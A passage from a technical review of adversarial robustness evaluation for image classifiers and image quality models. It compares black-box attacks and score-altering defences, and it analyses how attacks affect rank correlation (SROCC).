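| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The last three defences appeared more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but were less robust under RayS. For adversarial interpolation, PGD with cross-entropy had overstated robust accuracy by at least 28.4 percentage points. Switching to a margin loss or to Square Attack removed only about 6 of those points, so a score-based check would have missed most of the overstatement.

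Chen and Gu attribute the gap to the other attacks' use of a surrogate loss. Two images can have the same cross-entropy loss even though one has a strong rival class and is close to misclassification, while the other has many weak rivals. RayS instead compares distances to the boundary, and a shorter distance is always better for the attacker. This explanation fits the feature-scattering result, where the margin loss accounts for most of the gap. It is less convincing for adversarial interpolation, where the margin loss helped little. There, it may matter more that RayS starts outside the budget and so does not have to increase the loss from the clean image.

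On the two standard adversarially trained networks, RayS left accuracy 3.4 and 2.0 percentage points higher than the best gradient attack did. HopSkipJump was far weaker, leaving accuracies of 76.8% and 71.6%. Replacing PGD with either attack would have overstated the robustness of these networks.

### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks reduce the number of queries mainly by making better use of each estimate and by starting closer to the boundary. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, takes the first approach. It searches for the direction from the clean image in which the boundary is nearest. To test a slightly different direction, it makes one query at the current distance. If the label is still wrong, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction. ARS-OPT combines many of these tests to estimate the slope. It also uses momentum, making the estimate at a point ahead of the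 current direction, where earlier steps have been leading. A variant, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models.

The comparison covers 1,000 ImageNet images and two classifiers, the convolutional network Inception-v4 and the transformer Swin. The table shows mean $\ell_2$ distances for some of the attacks. CGBA-H searches along a semicircle, and ARS-OPT-S is a version of ARS-OPT that draws its directions from a smaller space.

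| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

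PARS-OPT's 3.05 on Inception-v4 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Its lead depends partly on substitute models that resemble the target. Without them, momentum clearly helped on Swin, but on Inception-v4 QEBA was slightly better than ARS-OPT-S after 10,000 queries. SurFree ran without its low-frequency directions in this comparison, which probably explains why it did worse than HopSkipJump.

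*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which focuses on choosing a good starting pattern. Without using any queries, it generates random noise that is strongest at the spatial frequencies where the clean image varies most, and takes the signs of that noise as the first pattern. On ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.078 along such patterns, compared with 0.518 along RayS's all-positive pattern, so the search starts close to a budget of 0.05. The attack then flips runs of equal signs together, which reduces the number of separate decisions from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000.

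Liu and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness assumptions, RayS's search approaches the sign pattern of the loss gradient, the same pattern that the single-step attack FGSM uses. This helps explain why RayS works on ordinary networks, but not why it beat PGD on three defences, because PGD already had the exact gradient there.

Another line of work changes the space in which the attacker collects votes. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) estimates the boundary's normal in a compressed representation of the image, which has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. According to the formula for votes, the same number of queries then gives a more accurate direction, but only among the changes the representation can express.

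## When query-based attacks also overstate robustness

A failed query-based attack, like a failed gradient attack, does not prove that a model is robust. Both give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be far too high. Gradient attacks fail when the gradient misleads the search, while query-based attacks fail when the model's outputs are misleading, either because they are randomised or because a defence alters the scores before the attacker sees them.

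### A front end that misleads gradient attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a model that resists gradient attacks although nothing in its design seems likely to mask gradients. They froze the parameters of a trained classifier and placed a front end before it. The front end is DnCNN, a convolutional network for removing noise from images, with a skip connection that carries the input past the convolutional layers and combines it with their output. The whole model is differentiable, and engineers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow.

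They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples computed for the whole model with PGD. They used a learning rate of around one millionth and made at most one pass through the data, whereas ordinary adversarial training takes dozens. The trained front end returns almost the same image it receives, so the classifier keeps its accuracy on clean images.

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Each ensemble contains three models and uses one, chosen at random, to answer each query. The margins of error are at most six percentage points.

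| Attack | One model | One model with front end | Ensemble | Ensemble with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from queries | 3% | 5% | 66% | 64% |
| PGD that leaves the front end out of the gradient | – | 0% | – | 3% |

The attack in the last row is a form of BPDA. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone, which works because the front end hardly changes the image.

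Square Attack showed that PGD had failed on the single model with a front end. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack left the model with 75% accuracy, so they did little better than PGD. Boytsov and colleagues obtained similar results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with vision transformers, and their training method produced the effect every time.

Vanishing gradients were not the cause. During attacks, no gradient values were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were smaller than 0.01. Other results did suggest gradient masking. Some accuracy remained even with a perturbation budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. PGD also worked better with estimated gradients than with exact ones. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, exact gradients worked better, leaving 42% accuracy compared with 53% for estimated gradients.

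### Why random ensembles defeat the queries

Plain PGD broke the ensemble without front ends, but the ensemble kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack. Randomness therefore weakened the query-based attack even without gradient masking. The ensemble with front ends resisted both kinds of attack, although its true robust accuracy was at most 3%.

The likely reason is how Square Attack accepts changes. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, 3 and 4 in the three networks, and the attacker has stored 2 as the best result so far. A change that reduces every lead by 0.5 produces 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The attacker keeps it only if the query happens to go to the first network, which has a one in three chance. A change that produces 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 is just as likely to be accepted, although it makes the other two networks harder to fool. The search therefore concentrates on one network, and the resulting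 image may not fool the others.

Plain PGD also takes each gradient from a randomly chosen network, yet it reduced accuracy to only 2%. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to the three networks sharing an architecture, which tends to let one perturbation fool them all. They tested this explanation with ensembles of three different architectures, adversarially trained and without front ends. In the ensemble trained with a budget of 2/255, the networks averaged 30% accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately. The random ensemble had 64% accuracy under PGD, but 29% under AutoAttack with averaged gradients. Averaging therefore overcame the randomness when the gradients were reliable.

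On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2% for both a single ResNet-18 and an ensemble of three without front ends. The three networks were probably copies of the same pretrained model, since the other results for ensembles and single models are also nearly the same. Adding a separately trained front end to each network raised accuracy under the attack to 48%, so small differences between front ends can be enough to disrupt the attack's search.

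An evaluator can easily miss this problem. When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests a version with only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to that version, but the CIFAR-10 ensemble with front ends still kept 70% accuracy. A model can also be random by accident if someone forgets to switch off dropout, which disables parts of a network at random during training.

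### Defences that change the scores

Other defences change only the scores the classifier returns. An early example, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022), changes them so that the loss an attacker computes rises in places where the true loss falls. An attacker can respond by reversing direction whenever the search stalls. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this raised Square Attack's success rate against one version of AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%. Three defences from 2026 try to avoid such weaknesses.

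#### Random Logit Scaling

Let $m$ be the random factor by which Random Logit Scaling multiplies the logits at one query. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the true probabilities of two classes, the attacker sees probabilities with the ratio

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^m .$$

If the correct class is three times as probable as its rival, a factor of 0.5 reduces the ratio to 1.7 and a factor of 10 raises it to 59,049. The ranking of the classes never changes. Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 43.1% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000. The attack had a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

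More queries hardly helped the standard attack. In another test its success rate was 44.5% after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries and 46.2% after 10,000. The acceptance rule explains this better than the "genuine robustness" the developers inferred. A query with a small factor makes the correct class's lead look small, and the attacker stores that value. A later change will usually look better only if its factor is also small, and only about one query in 2,000 has a factor below 1.

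The developers assumed an adaptive attacker who knows the defence but not the value of $m$, and who averages the scores from several queries on the same image. The attack's success rate was 36.3% without averaging and 42.5% when averaging 10 queries. Averaging 100 queries, in a run with fewer images, raised it to 73.2%. The developers did not test a loss that cancels the factor, such as the DLR loss. An attacker who receives the scaled logits, as they assume, could use such a loss to remove the randomness without repeating queries.

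#### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, use a fixed rule instead of a random one. The defence changes the margin, the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If the true margin lies a distance $r$ above the lower end $b$ of its interval, the attacker sees one of two values:

$$b+h\tau+(1-h)\,r\qquad\text{or}\qquad b+h\tau-h\,r .$$

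Each interval consists of narrow bands, and the two formulas apply in alternate bands. Under the first formula a better adversarial candidate has a lower reported margin, and under the second it has a higher one. With the published settings, $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, a search could go as follows:

| True margin of the candidate | Reported margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.90 | Starting point |
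| 2.85 | 0.945 | Keep |
| 2.70 | 3.69 | Reject |
| 2.60 | 1.02 | Reject |
| 2.87 | 0.939 | Keep |

After the second candidate, the attacker does not recognize any smaller positive margin as an improvement. It rejects two better candidates and then keeps a worse one. The search would succeed only if a change were large enough to alter the label.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended models classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 2,500 queries. They ran Square Attack with its standard acceptance rule and with three alternatives, which were reversing direction after 23 steps without progress, accepting worse candidates half the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less and less often. The table shows the accuracy that remained on a WideResNet-50 after the attacks.

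| Acceptance rule | No defence | AAA, linear version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accept worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

They treat 60.9% as the defence's worst case. But the same attack left 58.1% on the undefended network, where the standard attack left 1.6%. Simulated annealing was therefore a weak attack on this network with or without the defence, so its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

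They also prove a result for a version that chooses between the two formulas at random, using the first with probability $p$. If no step changes the true margin by more than $\eta$, and the clean image's margin is at least $\tau$, the standard search succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\eta)/\eta\rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. This limits what one search rule can find, and it does not limit how many adversarial examples exist. Fu and colleagues themselves prefer the fixed version, because an attacker could repeat a query to the random one until both values appear and then use the higher value, which always falls as the true margin falls. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when $p=0.5$. The correct figure is three, the same as for tossing a coin until both sides have come up.

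#### Gradient confusion

The defence of Javeri and colleagues chooses the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. This requires computing how each logit depends on the pixels, which adds about 15% to the running time. The defence keeps the predicted label, and in the tests it could change the probabilities by a total of at most 0.5 before a final rescaling.

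If the true and apparent gradients form an angle $\theta$, a small random step has a probability of about $\theta/\pi$ of looking helpful when it is harmful, or the reverse. The measured angles averaged about 25 to 28 degrees during attacks on CIFAR-10, so an attack would misjudge about 15% of small steps. An attacker who followed the apparent gradient at such an angle would still make almost 90% of the progress possible along the true one. The angle alone therefore cannot easily explain why the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, a result measured with a limit of only 1,000 queries.

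The adaptive tests used ImageNet and the transformer ViT-B/16. Averaging over ten repeated queries gave a success rate of 24.0%, and reversing direction when the search stalled gave 30.1%. Javeri and colleagues present 30.1% as the worst case, but plain Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on this model. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence is deterministic and returns the same answer each time, so the repeats only used up queries.

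### Hidden adversarial examples remain

All three defences keep the predicted label of every input. If a classifier $f$ and its defended version $g$ always give the same label, they have exactly the same adversarial examples, so

$$R_g^{*}(\varepsilon)=R_f^{*}(\varepsilon).$$

Any attack on the undefended network therefore also gives an upper bound on the defended network's robust accuracy. Square Attack left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 1.6% accuracy, so the true robust accuracy with Dashed Line Defense is at most 1.6%. The reported worst case of 60.9% is at least 59.3 percentage points too high.

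| | Random Logit Scaling | Dashed Line Defense | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack's success, undefended | 100% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Square Attack's success, defended | 43.1% | 27.7% | 30.7% |
| Adaptive attacker | Averages repeated queries | Changes the acceptance rule | Averages queries or reverses direction |
| Tests with decision-based attacks | None | None | None |
| Tests with white-box attacks | None | None | None |
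| Removes adversarial examples | No | No | No |

The success rates come from different networks and query limits, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The lack of decision-based tests matters more, because these defences have no effect on an attacker who uses only the predicted labels. Fu and colleagues write that their defence neither helps nor harms against decision-based attacks. RayS, which is one of these attacks, would fool a defended network exactly as often as the undefended one.

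A company that runs a public service may still find such a defence useful, since it can increase the number of queries an attack needs. But an attacker can ignore the scores, so the defence can't raise that number above what the best label-only attack needs. On ResNet-50, RayS, a label-only attack, needed about eight times as many queries as Square Attack, which uses scores.

Services can also check query history and flag accounts that submit many similar inputs. Fu and colleagues note that this limits how many queries an attacker can make. Such monitoring protects the service but doesn't make the model more robust, and it doesn't limit an evaluator who has a private copy of the model.

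### Two studies that seem to disagree

Large comparisons of black-box attacks have reached conclusions that seem contradictory. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) examined nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and found that seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and found that even simple adversarial training stopped most of them. LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded on 87.39% of images against a standard model but on only 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020.

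The two studies tested different kinds of defence. *Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences that rely on ensembles, image transformations, detectors and unusual network designs. Four of them, including k-Winners-Take-All and the ensemble trained for diverse predictions, are among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke with white-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues concentrated on adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the type with the best record against gradient attacks.

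Mahmood and colleagues also used a different kind of attacker from Boytsov and colleagues. They had the defended classifier label training images, then trained a substitute on those labels to imitate the defence. They tried this with between 1% and 100% of the training data. They left out attacks that only send queries, because gradient masking can neutralise score-based attacks and randomness can weaken decision-based ones. Their method therefore avoided the failures that Boytsov and colleagues later measured in Square Attack.

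Many of the attacks in *RobustBlack* depend on a substitute model that resembles the target, and standard models are poor substitutes for adversarially trained ones. One of these attacks, BASES, uses queries to adjust how much weight each of several substitutes gets. When Djilani and colleagues used robust models as the substitutes, its success rate against the most robust targets rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Across attacks and targets, robust substitutes raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

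Both findings can therefore be true. Many defences without adversarial training offer little protection even from an attacker who cannot see their parameters, while adversarial training resists most existing black-box attacks. But the low success rates of these attacks overstate the robustness of adversarially trained models. The best ImageNet model that Boytsov and colleagues list from RobustBench classified 78.9% of clean images correctly and 59.6% under AutoAttack with the same budget of 4/255, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. An older model lost only 2.17% of its correct answers to LGV because the attack was weak.

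Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks can serve as a proxy for robustness to black-box attacks. This is reasonable for adversarially trained models with informative gradients, but it fails for the single ResNet-18 with a front end, whose accuracy was 88% under PGD and 1% under Square Attack.

### Combining attacks input by input

An evaluation that combines gradient and query-based attacks should count an input as robust only if it survives all of them. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $i$ correctly after attack $j$, and 0 otherwise. The combined robust accuracy is

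$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j c_{ij}\;\le\;\min_j\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the result of the best single attack. If one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 7, each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%. Fu et al. and Javeri et al. both report only the best single adaptive attack, so combining each paper's own attacks in this way might give a lower accuracy.

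The attacks should include gradient attacks on the full model, gradient attacks that bypass suspicious components, transfer attacks from the undefended classifier, and score-based and decision-based query attacks. To save time, the evaluator can run the fastest attack first and try each later attack only on the images that are still unbroken. For a deterministic model, this gives the same set of robust images as running every attack on every image, provided each attack would behave the same way in both cases.

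The evaluator should also plot robust accuracy against the number of queries for each query-based attack. If the curve is still falling at the query limit, the limit is too low. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the limit is high enough. In Random Logit Scaling, the standard attack stopped improving after 1,000 queries, but averaging 100 answers per step found many more adversarial examples. The evaluator should therefore plot separate curves for different numbers of repetitions per step and count every repetition towards the query total. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving them takes four times as many queries.

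Every adaptive attack should also run on the undefended model as a control. This would have exposed the weakness of simulated annealing at once.

Randomised models need a further rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. If a model misclassifies a clean image in 5% of runs, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 runs, even without an attack. The evaluator should choose the final adversarial image first, then test it with new random draws and report how often the model misclassifies it.

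Boytsov and colleagues followed part of this procedure when they tested CIFAR-10 models. The classifiers had been adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255 before a front end was added, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255. Each row except the last shows the accuracy left after adding another attack to those above it.

| Attacks | One model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
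| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square Attack added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifier without its front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Four-fifths of the ensemble's apparent robustness depended on leaving out the transfer attack. The last row shows the result for that attack alone, so robustness could be even lower if we took the lowest result for each input across all the attacks.

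## Why rank correlation over a dataset is hard to attack

Finding the lowest SROCC that a perturbation budget allows is hard for four reasons. Ranks change only in discrete steps, the best change to one image depends on the other images, optimizing all the images jointly involves a huge number of variables, and a large drop in SROCC requires control over many images.

Most researchers who test image quality models avoid these obstacles by attacking each image's score separately and computing SROCC afterwards. This gives a valid but often loose bound on the worst case.

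### Ranks change only in jumps

Let $s_j=f(x_j)$ be the model's score for image $j$. By the chain rule, the gradient of SROCC with respect to that image's pixels is

$$\nabla_{x_j}\text{SROCC}=\frac{\partial\,\text{SROCC}}{\partial s_j}\;\nabla_{x_j}f(x_j).$$

As Yang and colleagues point out, the function that turns scores into ranks is piecewise constant, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. The chain rule multiplies the model's own gradient $\nabla f$ by this derivative, so the product is zero almost everywhere, even if $\nabla f$ is perfectly informative. PGD uses the sign of this product, which is also zero, so it leaves the image unchanged.

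This differs from gradient masking because the problem is in the measure, not the model, so random restarts and higher numerical precision don't help. The attacker has to replace the ranking step with a smooth approximation, such as soft ranks.

The five invented images from the background section illustrate the flat stretches in SROCC. The model scored them 66 (A), 62 (C), 60 (B), 55 (D) and 50 (E). Image D can take any score between 50 and 60 without changing SROCC. At 60.1 it passes B, and SROCC with MOS drops at once from 0.9 to 0.7.

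In general, if two neighbours in the model's ranking trade places and their ranks in the reference list differ by $g$, SROCC changes by

$$\frac{12\,g}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of images. For D and B, $g=2$ and $N=5$, which gives 0.2. With 232 images, such a swap changes SROCC by at most 0.0002. If 232 scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, neighbours would be 0.43 points apart, so an attacker who tried smaller changes would see no effect at all.

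### The best change to one image depends on the others

Suppose three images P, Q and R have clean scores of 60, 50 and 40, and an attacker can move each score by up to 12 points. The attacker wants the lowest possible SROCC between the scores before and after the attack, and can reach −1 by lowering P to 48, raising R to 52 and leaving Q at 50.

Now suppose the attacker considers Q alone, with P and R at their clean scores. Leaving Q at 50 keeps SROCC at 1, while raising it to 62 puts it above P and lowers SROCC to 0.5, so the attacker would raise Q. But once P and R have moved to 48 and 52, raising Q to 62 increases SROCC from −1 to −0.5, so the best change to Q in isolation weakens the joint attack.

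An attacker could change the images one at a time and recompute SROCC after each change, but the result would depend on the order of the images, and an early choice could turn out to be wrong later.

However, changing image P's pixels can change image Q's rank but not its score. If the attacker knew the right target score for every image, they could therefore perturb each image separately to reach its target. Yang and colleagues built their attack on this fact.

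### The joint problem has millions of variables

Yang and colleagues ran their tests on 232 photographs from CLIVE, a dataset of pictures with the distortions that real cameras produce. One of their four models, DBCNN, takes colour images of 500 by 500 pixels. A joint attack on it has

$$232\times500\times500\times3=174{,}000{,}000$$

variables. The other three models take crops of 224 by 224 pixels, which reduces the number to about 35 million.

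Robustness tests on classifiers involve a similar total number of variables. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 contain about 31 million values, but an attack on robust accuracy splits into 10,000 separate problems of 3,072 variables each, while an attack on SROCC can't be split this way.

Yang and colleagues argue against optimising SROCC directly because of the number of variables and the memory needed for every image's gradient. Memory is a smaller problem than this suggests, since a gradient with 174 million entries takes about 0.7 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. An attacker with a smooth substitute for SROCC can also use the chain rule to process one image at a time. The attacker computes all the scores, finds the derivative of the objective with respect to each score, and then passes each derivative back through the model separately. One step then takes about as much computation as one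 PGD step on every image.

The number of variables is a greater obstacle for an attacker who has only queries than for one who can compute gradients, because gradient estimates become less accurate as the number of variables grows.

### One image can hardly move the correlation

Let $r_i$ be image $i$'s rank by the model and $m_i$ its rank in the reference list. Without ties, SROCC equals

$$\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(r_i-\frac{N+1}{2}\Big)\Big(m_i-\frac{N+1}{2}\Big).$$

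Suppose the attacker changes only image $j$, and its score passes those of a set $K$ of other images. The rank of $j$ changes by the number of images in $K$, and each image in $K$ shifts by one place in the opposite direction. The size of the change in SROCC is therefore

$$|\Delta|=\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}\,\Big|\sum_{i\in K}(m_j-m_i)\Big| .$$

The sum is largest if $j$ is first or last in the reference list and passes all the others. The differences are then $1,2,\dots,N-1$, which add up to $N(N-1)/2$, so

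$$|\Delta|\;\le\;\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}\cdot\frac{N(N-1)}{2}=\frac{6}{N+1}.$$

Changing the rank of one image can change SROCC by at most 0.026 in a set of 232 images and 0.24 in a set of 24. An attacker who only wants to move one photograph from last place to first in a search ranking can therefore succeed with little effect on the SROCC of a large set. A large drop in SROCC matters mainly to an evaluator, or to someone who controls many of the images.

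The bound also gives a minimum number of images to attack. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, DBCNN's scores had an SROCC of 0.868 with MOS, so an attacker would have to change at least 34 of the 232 images to bring the SROCC to zero.

To see how many images are enough, suppose the attacker can give any image any score. The attacker exchanges the scores of the best and worst images, then those of the second-best and second-worst, and so on inwards. After changing a share $c$ of a large set, the SROCC with the clean scores is about

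$$2(1-c)^3-1 .$$

The rank correlation reaches zero at $c=0.21$, when 48 of the 232 images have changed, and falls to −0.75 when half have changed. A real attacker would probably need to change more images, because the perturbation budget limits how far each score can move.

The table compares four changes to a set of 232 images, with the clean scores as the reference. The sum of squared rank differences, $\sum d^2$, determines SROCC.

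| Change | $\sum d^2$ | SROCC | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 15 points to every score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the best image to last place | $N(N-1)$ | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Swap the upper and lower halves, keeping the order within each | $N^3/4$ | −0.500 | −0.004 |
| Reverse the whole order | $N(N^2-1)/3$ | −1 | −1 |

When the halves swap, every image moves by $N/2$ places, which gives

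$$\text{SROCC}=1-\frac{6}{N(N^2-1)}\cdot\frac{N^3}{4}=1-\frac{1.5\,N^2}{N^2-1}\approx-0.5 .$$

Kendall's coefficient is close to zero for the same change because only pairs with one item from each half reverse order, and these are about half of all pairs.

An attack that lowers the scores in the upper half and raises those in the lower half by the same amount can't push SROCC below about −0.5. Fully reversing the ranking requires changing different images' scores by different amounts.

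### The reference list and ties

After an attack, some researchers compute SROCC between the model's new scores and MOS, and others compute it between the new scores and the model's own clean scores. The two correlations can move in opposite directions. Among the five invented images, B and C are the only pair that the model ranks differently from people. An attacker who swaps the model's ranks for B and C lowers the correlation with the clean scores from 1 to 0.9 and raises the correlation with MOS from 0.9 to 1.

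If the attack completely reverses the clean order, the correlation with MOS changes sign but keeps its magnitude, so DBCNN's would go from 0.868 to −0.868. An attacker who reversed the MOS order instead could in principle reach −1.

For less extreme attacks, one correlation only limits the other. Let $\rho_a$ be the SROCC between attacked and clean scores, and $\rho_c$ the SROCC between clean scores and MOS. The SROCC between attacked scores and MOS then lies between

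$$\rho_a\rho_c-\sqrt{(1-\rho_a^2)(1-\rho_c^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad\rho_a\rho_c+\sqrt{(1-\rho_a^2)(1-\rho_c^2)} .$$

*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a transfer attack on no-reference quality models and measured the SROCC between each model's scores before and after the attack. On CLIVE, this was 0.675 for HyperIQA. Yang and colleagues measured an SROCC of 0.879 between HyperIQA's scores and MOS on the same dataset without an attack. If a model had both values, its SROCC with MOS after the attack could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.95.

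Ties cause a different problem. Yang and colleagues clip all scores to the range from 0 to 100, so a strong attack can push many images to the same score. Suppose an attacker adds 45 points to each of the five invented scores. The top four images end at 100 and E ends at 95. No pair has reversed, but the top four are now tied.

Tied images usually get the average of their ranks, here 2.5 each, and SROCC is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks. Its value against the clean scores is then 0.71. The simplified formula with $\sum d^2$ gives 0.75, which is wrong because the formula holds only without ties. A program that breaks ties by file order could return anything from 0 to 1. If every image reaches 100, SROCC is undefined because one of the lists is constant.

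An evaluator can avoid most of these ties by ranking the scores before clipping. This also helps a gradient attack, because clipping has a derivative of zero outside the range.

### The usual shortcut: raise each score, then compute SROCC

A recent example comes from Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*. BiRQA is a full-reference quality model, meaning that it compares a distorted image with its pristine original. The attacker may change only the distorted image $x_d$ and leaves the reference $x_r$ alone:

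$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} f(x_r,\,x_d+\delta).$$

This objective is defined for a single image and pushes every score up. The researchers attacked the test images of KADID-10k, a dataset of 10,125 distorted versions of 81 photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation (SROCC) between the attacked images' scores and the mean opinion scores (MOS).

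They also tested a defence called anchored adversarial training. In each training batch of 16 images, eight stay clean and serve as anchors. For each attacked image, the method finds the anchors with the nearest MOS above and below its own. It penalises the model if the attacked image's score rises above the upper anchor's or falls below the lower anchor's. The model is therefore trained on the order of the images as well as their scores.

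| Attack | Undefended BiRQA | With anchored adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| FGSM | 0.568 | 0.832 |
| FACPA, a trained perturbation generator | 0.503 | 0.813 |
| AutoAttack | 0.350 | 0.597 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.295 | 0.610 |

The defence clearly helps against these attacks. It costs 0.013 on clean images and raises SROCC under AutoAttack by 0.247.

Gushchin and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's largest error in a batch. If the anchors' scores are within 0.1 of MOS, each attacked image has anchors within 0.25 on both sides, and the ranking loss is at most 0.01 on a ten-point scale, then no score is off by more than $0.1+0.25+10\times0.01=0.45$, and two images whose MOS values differ by more than 0.9 keep their order. But the ranking loss depends on the adversarial examples in that batch, and a stronger attack could increase it, so the theorem doesn't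 guarantee a minimum SROCC in the worst case.

The query-based tests in *BiRQA* use a different measure, the model's agreement with human choices on BAPPS, a dataset in which people chose between two distorted versions of an image. Square Attack reduced the undefended model's agreement from 79.4% to 57.1%, and Parsimonious, another query-based attack, reduced it to 57.4%. The defended model's agreement was 78.2% on clean images, 69.0% under Square Attack and 70.3% under Parsimonious.

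Each choice involves only two images, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate changes across a dataset. Accuracy on these choices can't be converted into SROCC, and it doesn't show how far a query-based attack could lower BiRQA's SROCC on KADID-10k.

### Why the correlation falls although nobody aimed at it

Let $g_i$ be the number of points by which an attack raises image $i$. If image $i$ originally scored higher than image $j$, the pair reverses when

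$$g_j-g_i>s_i-s_j .$$

An attack changes the order of the images only if it shifts their scores by different amounts, and those differences have to exceed the gaps between the clean scores. This condition doesn't depend on the average gain in score.

Published results fit this. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an attack by Korhonen and You changed DBCNN's scores by an average of 10.1 points but lowered their SROCC with MOS only from 0.868 to 0.842. In *SEGA*, the attack that changed HyperIQA's scores more on average did less damage to their order. An attack by Korhonen and You moved the scores by 16.5 points, and their SROCC with the clean scores was still 0.858. The new attack by Liu and colleagues moved them by only 12.2 points but reduced the SROCC to 0.675.

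Limited room at the top of the scale can increase the effect. An image that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, while one that scores 40 can gain 60. A simple model of this is

$$s_i'=a+(1-b)\,s_i+e_i ,$$

where $a$ is a constant, $b$ is the share of the original differences that the attack removes, and $e_i$ is a variation unrelated to the clean score. Pearson's correlation between the scores before and after is

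$$\frac{(1-b)\,\sigma_s}{\sqrt{(1-b)^2\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $s_i$ and $e_i$.

Suppose $\sigma_s$ is 15 points and $\sigma_e$ is 5. With no compression, the correlation is 0.95. If the attack removes 80% of the original differences, images that were 30 points apart end up 6 apart on average. The same 5-point variation now reorders many of them, and the correlation falls to 0.51.

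In this model, the correlation reaches zero when $b=1$, because the final scores no longer depend on the clean ones. It becomes negative only if images that started low tend to finish above those that started high. An attacker trying to raise every score has no particular reason to cause that reversal. The lowest SROCC in the *BiRQA* tests on KADID-10k was 0.239, for LPIPS, an older undefended model.

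### Why the result is only an upper bound

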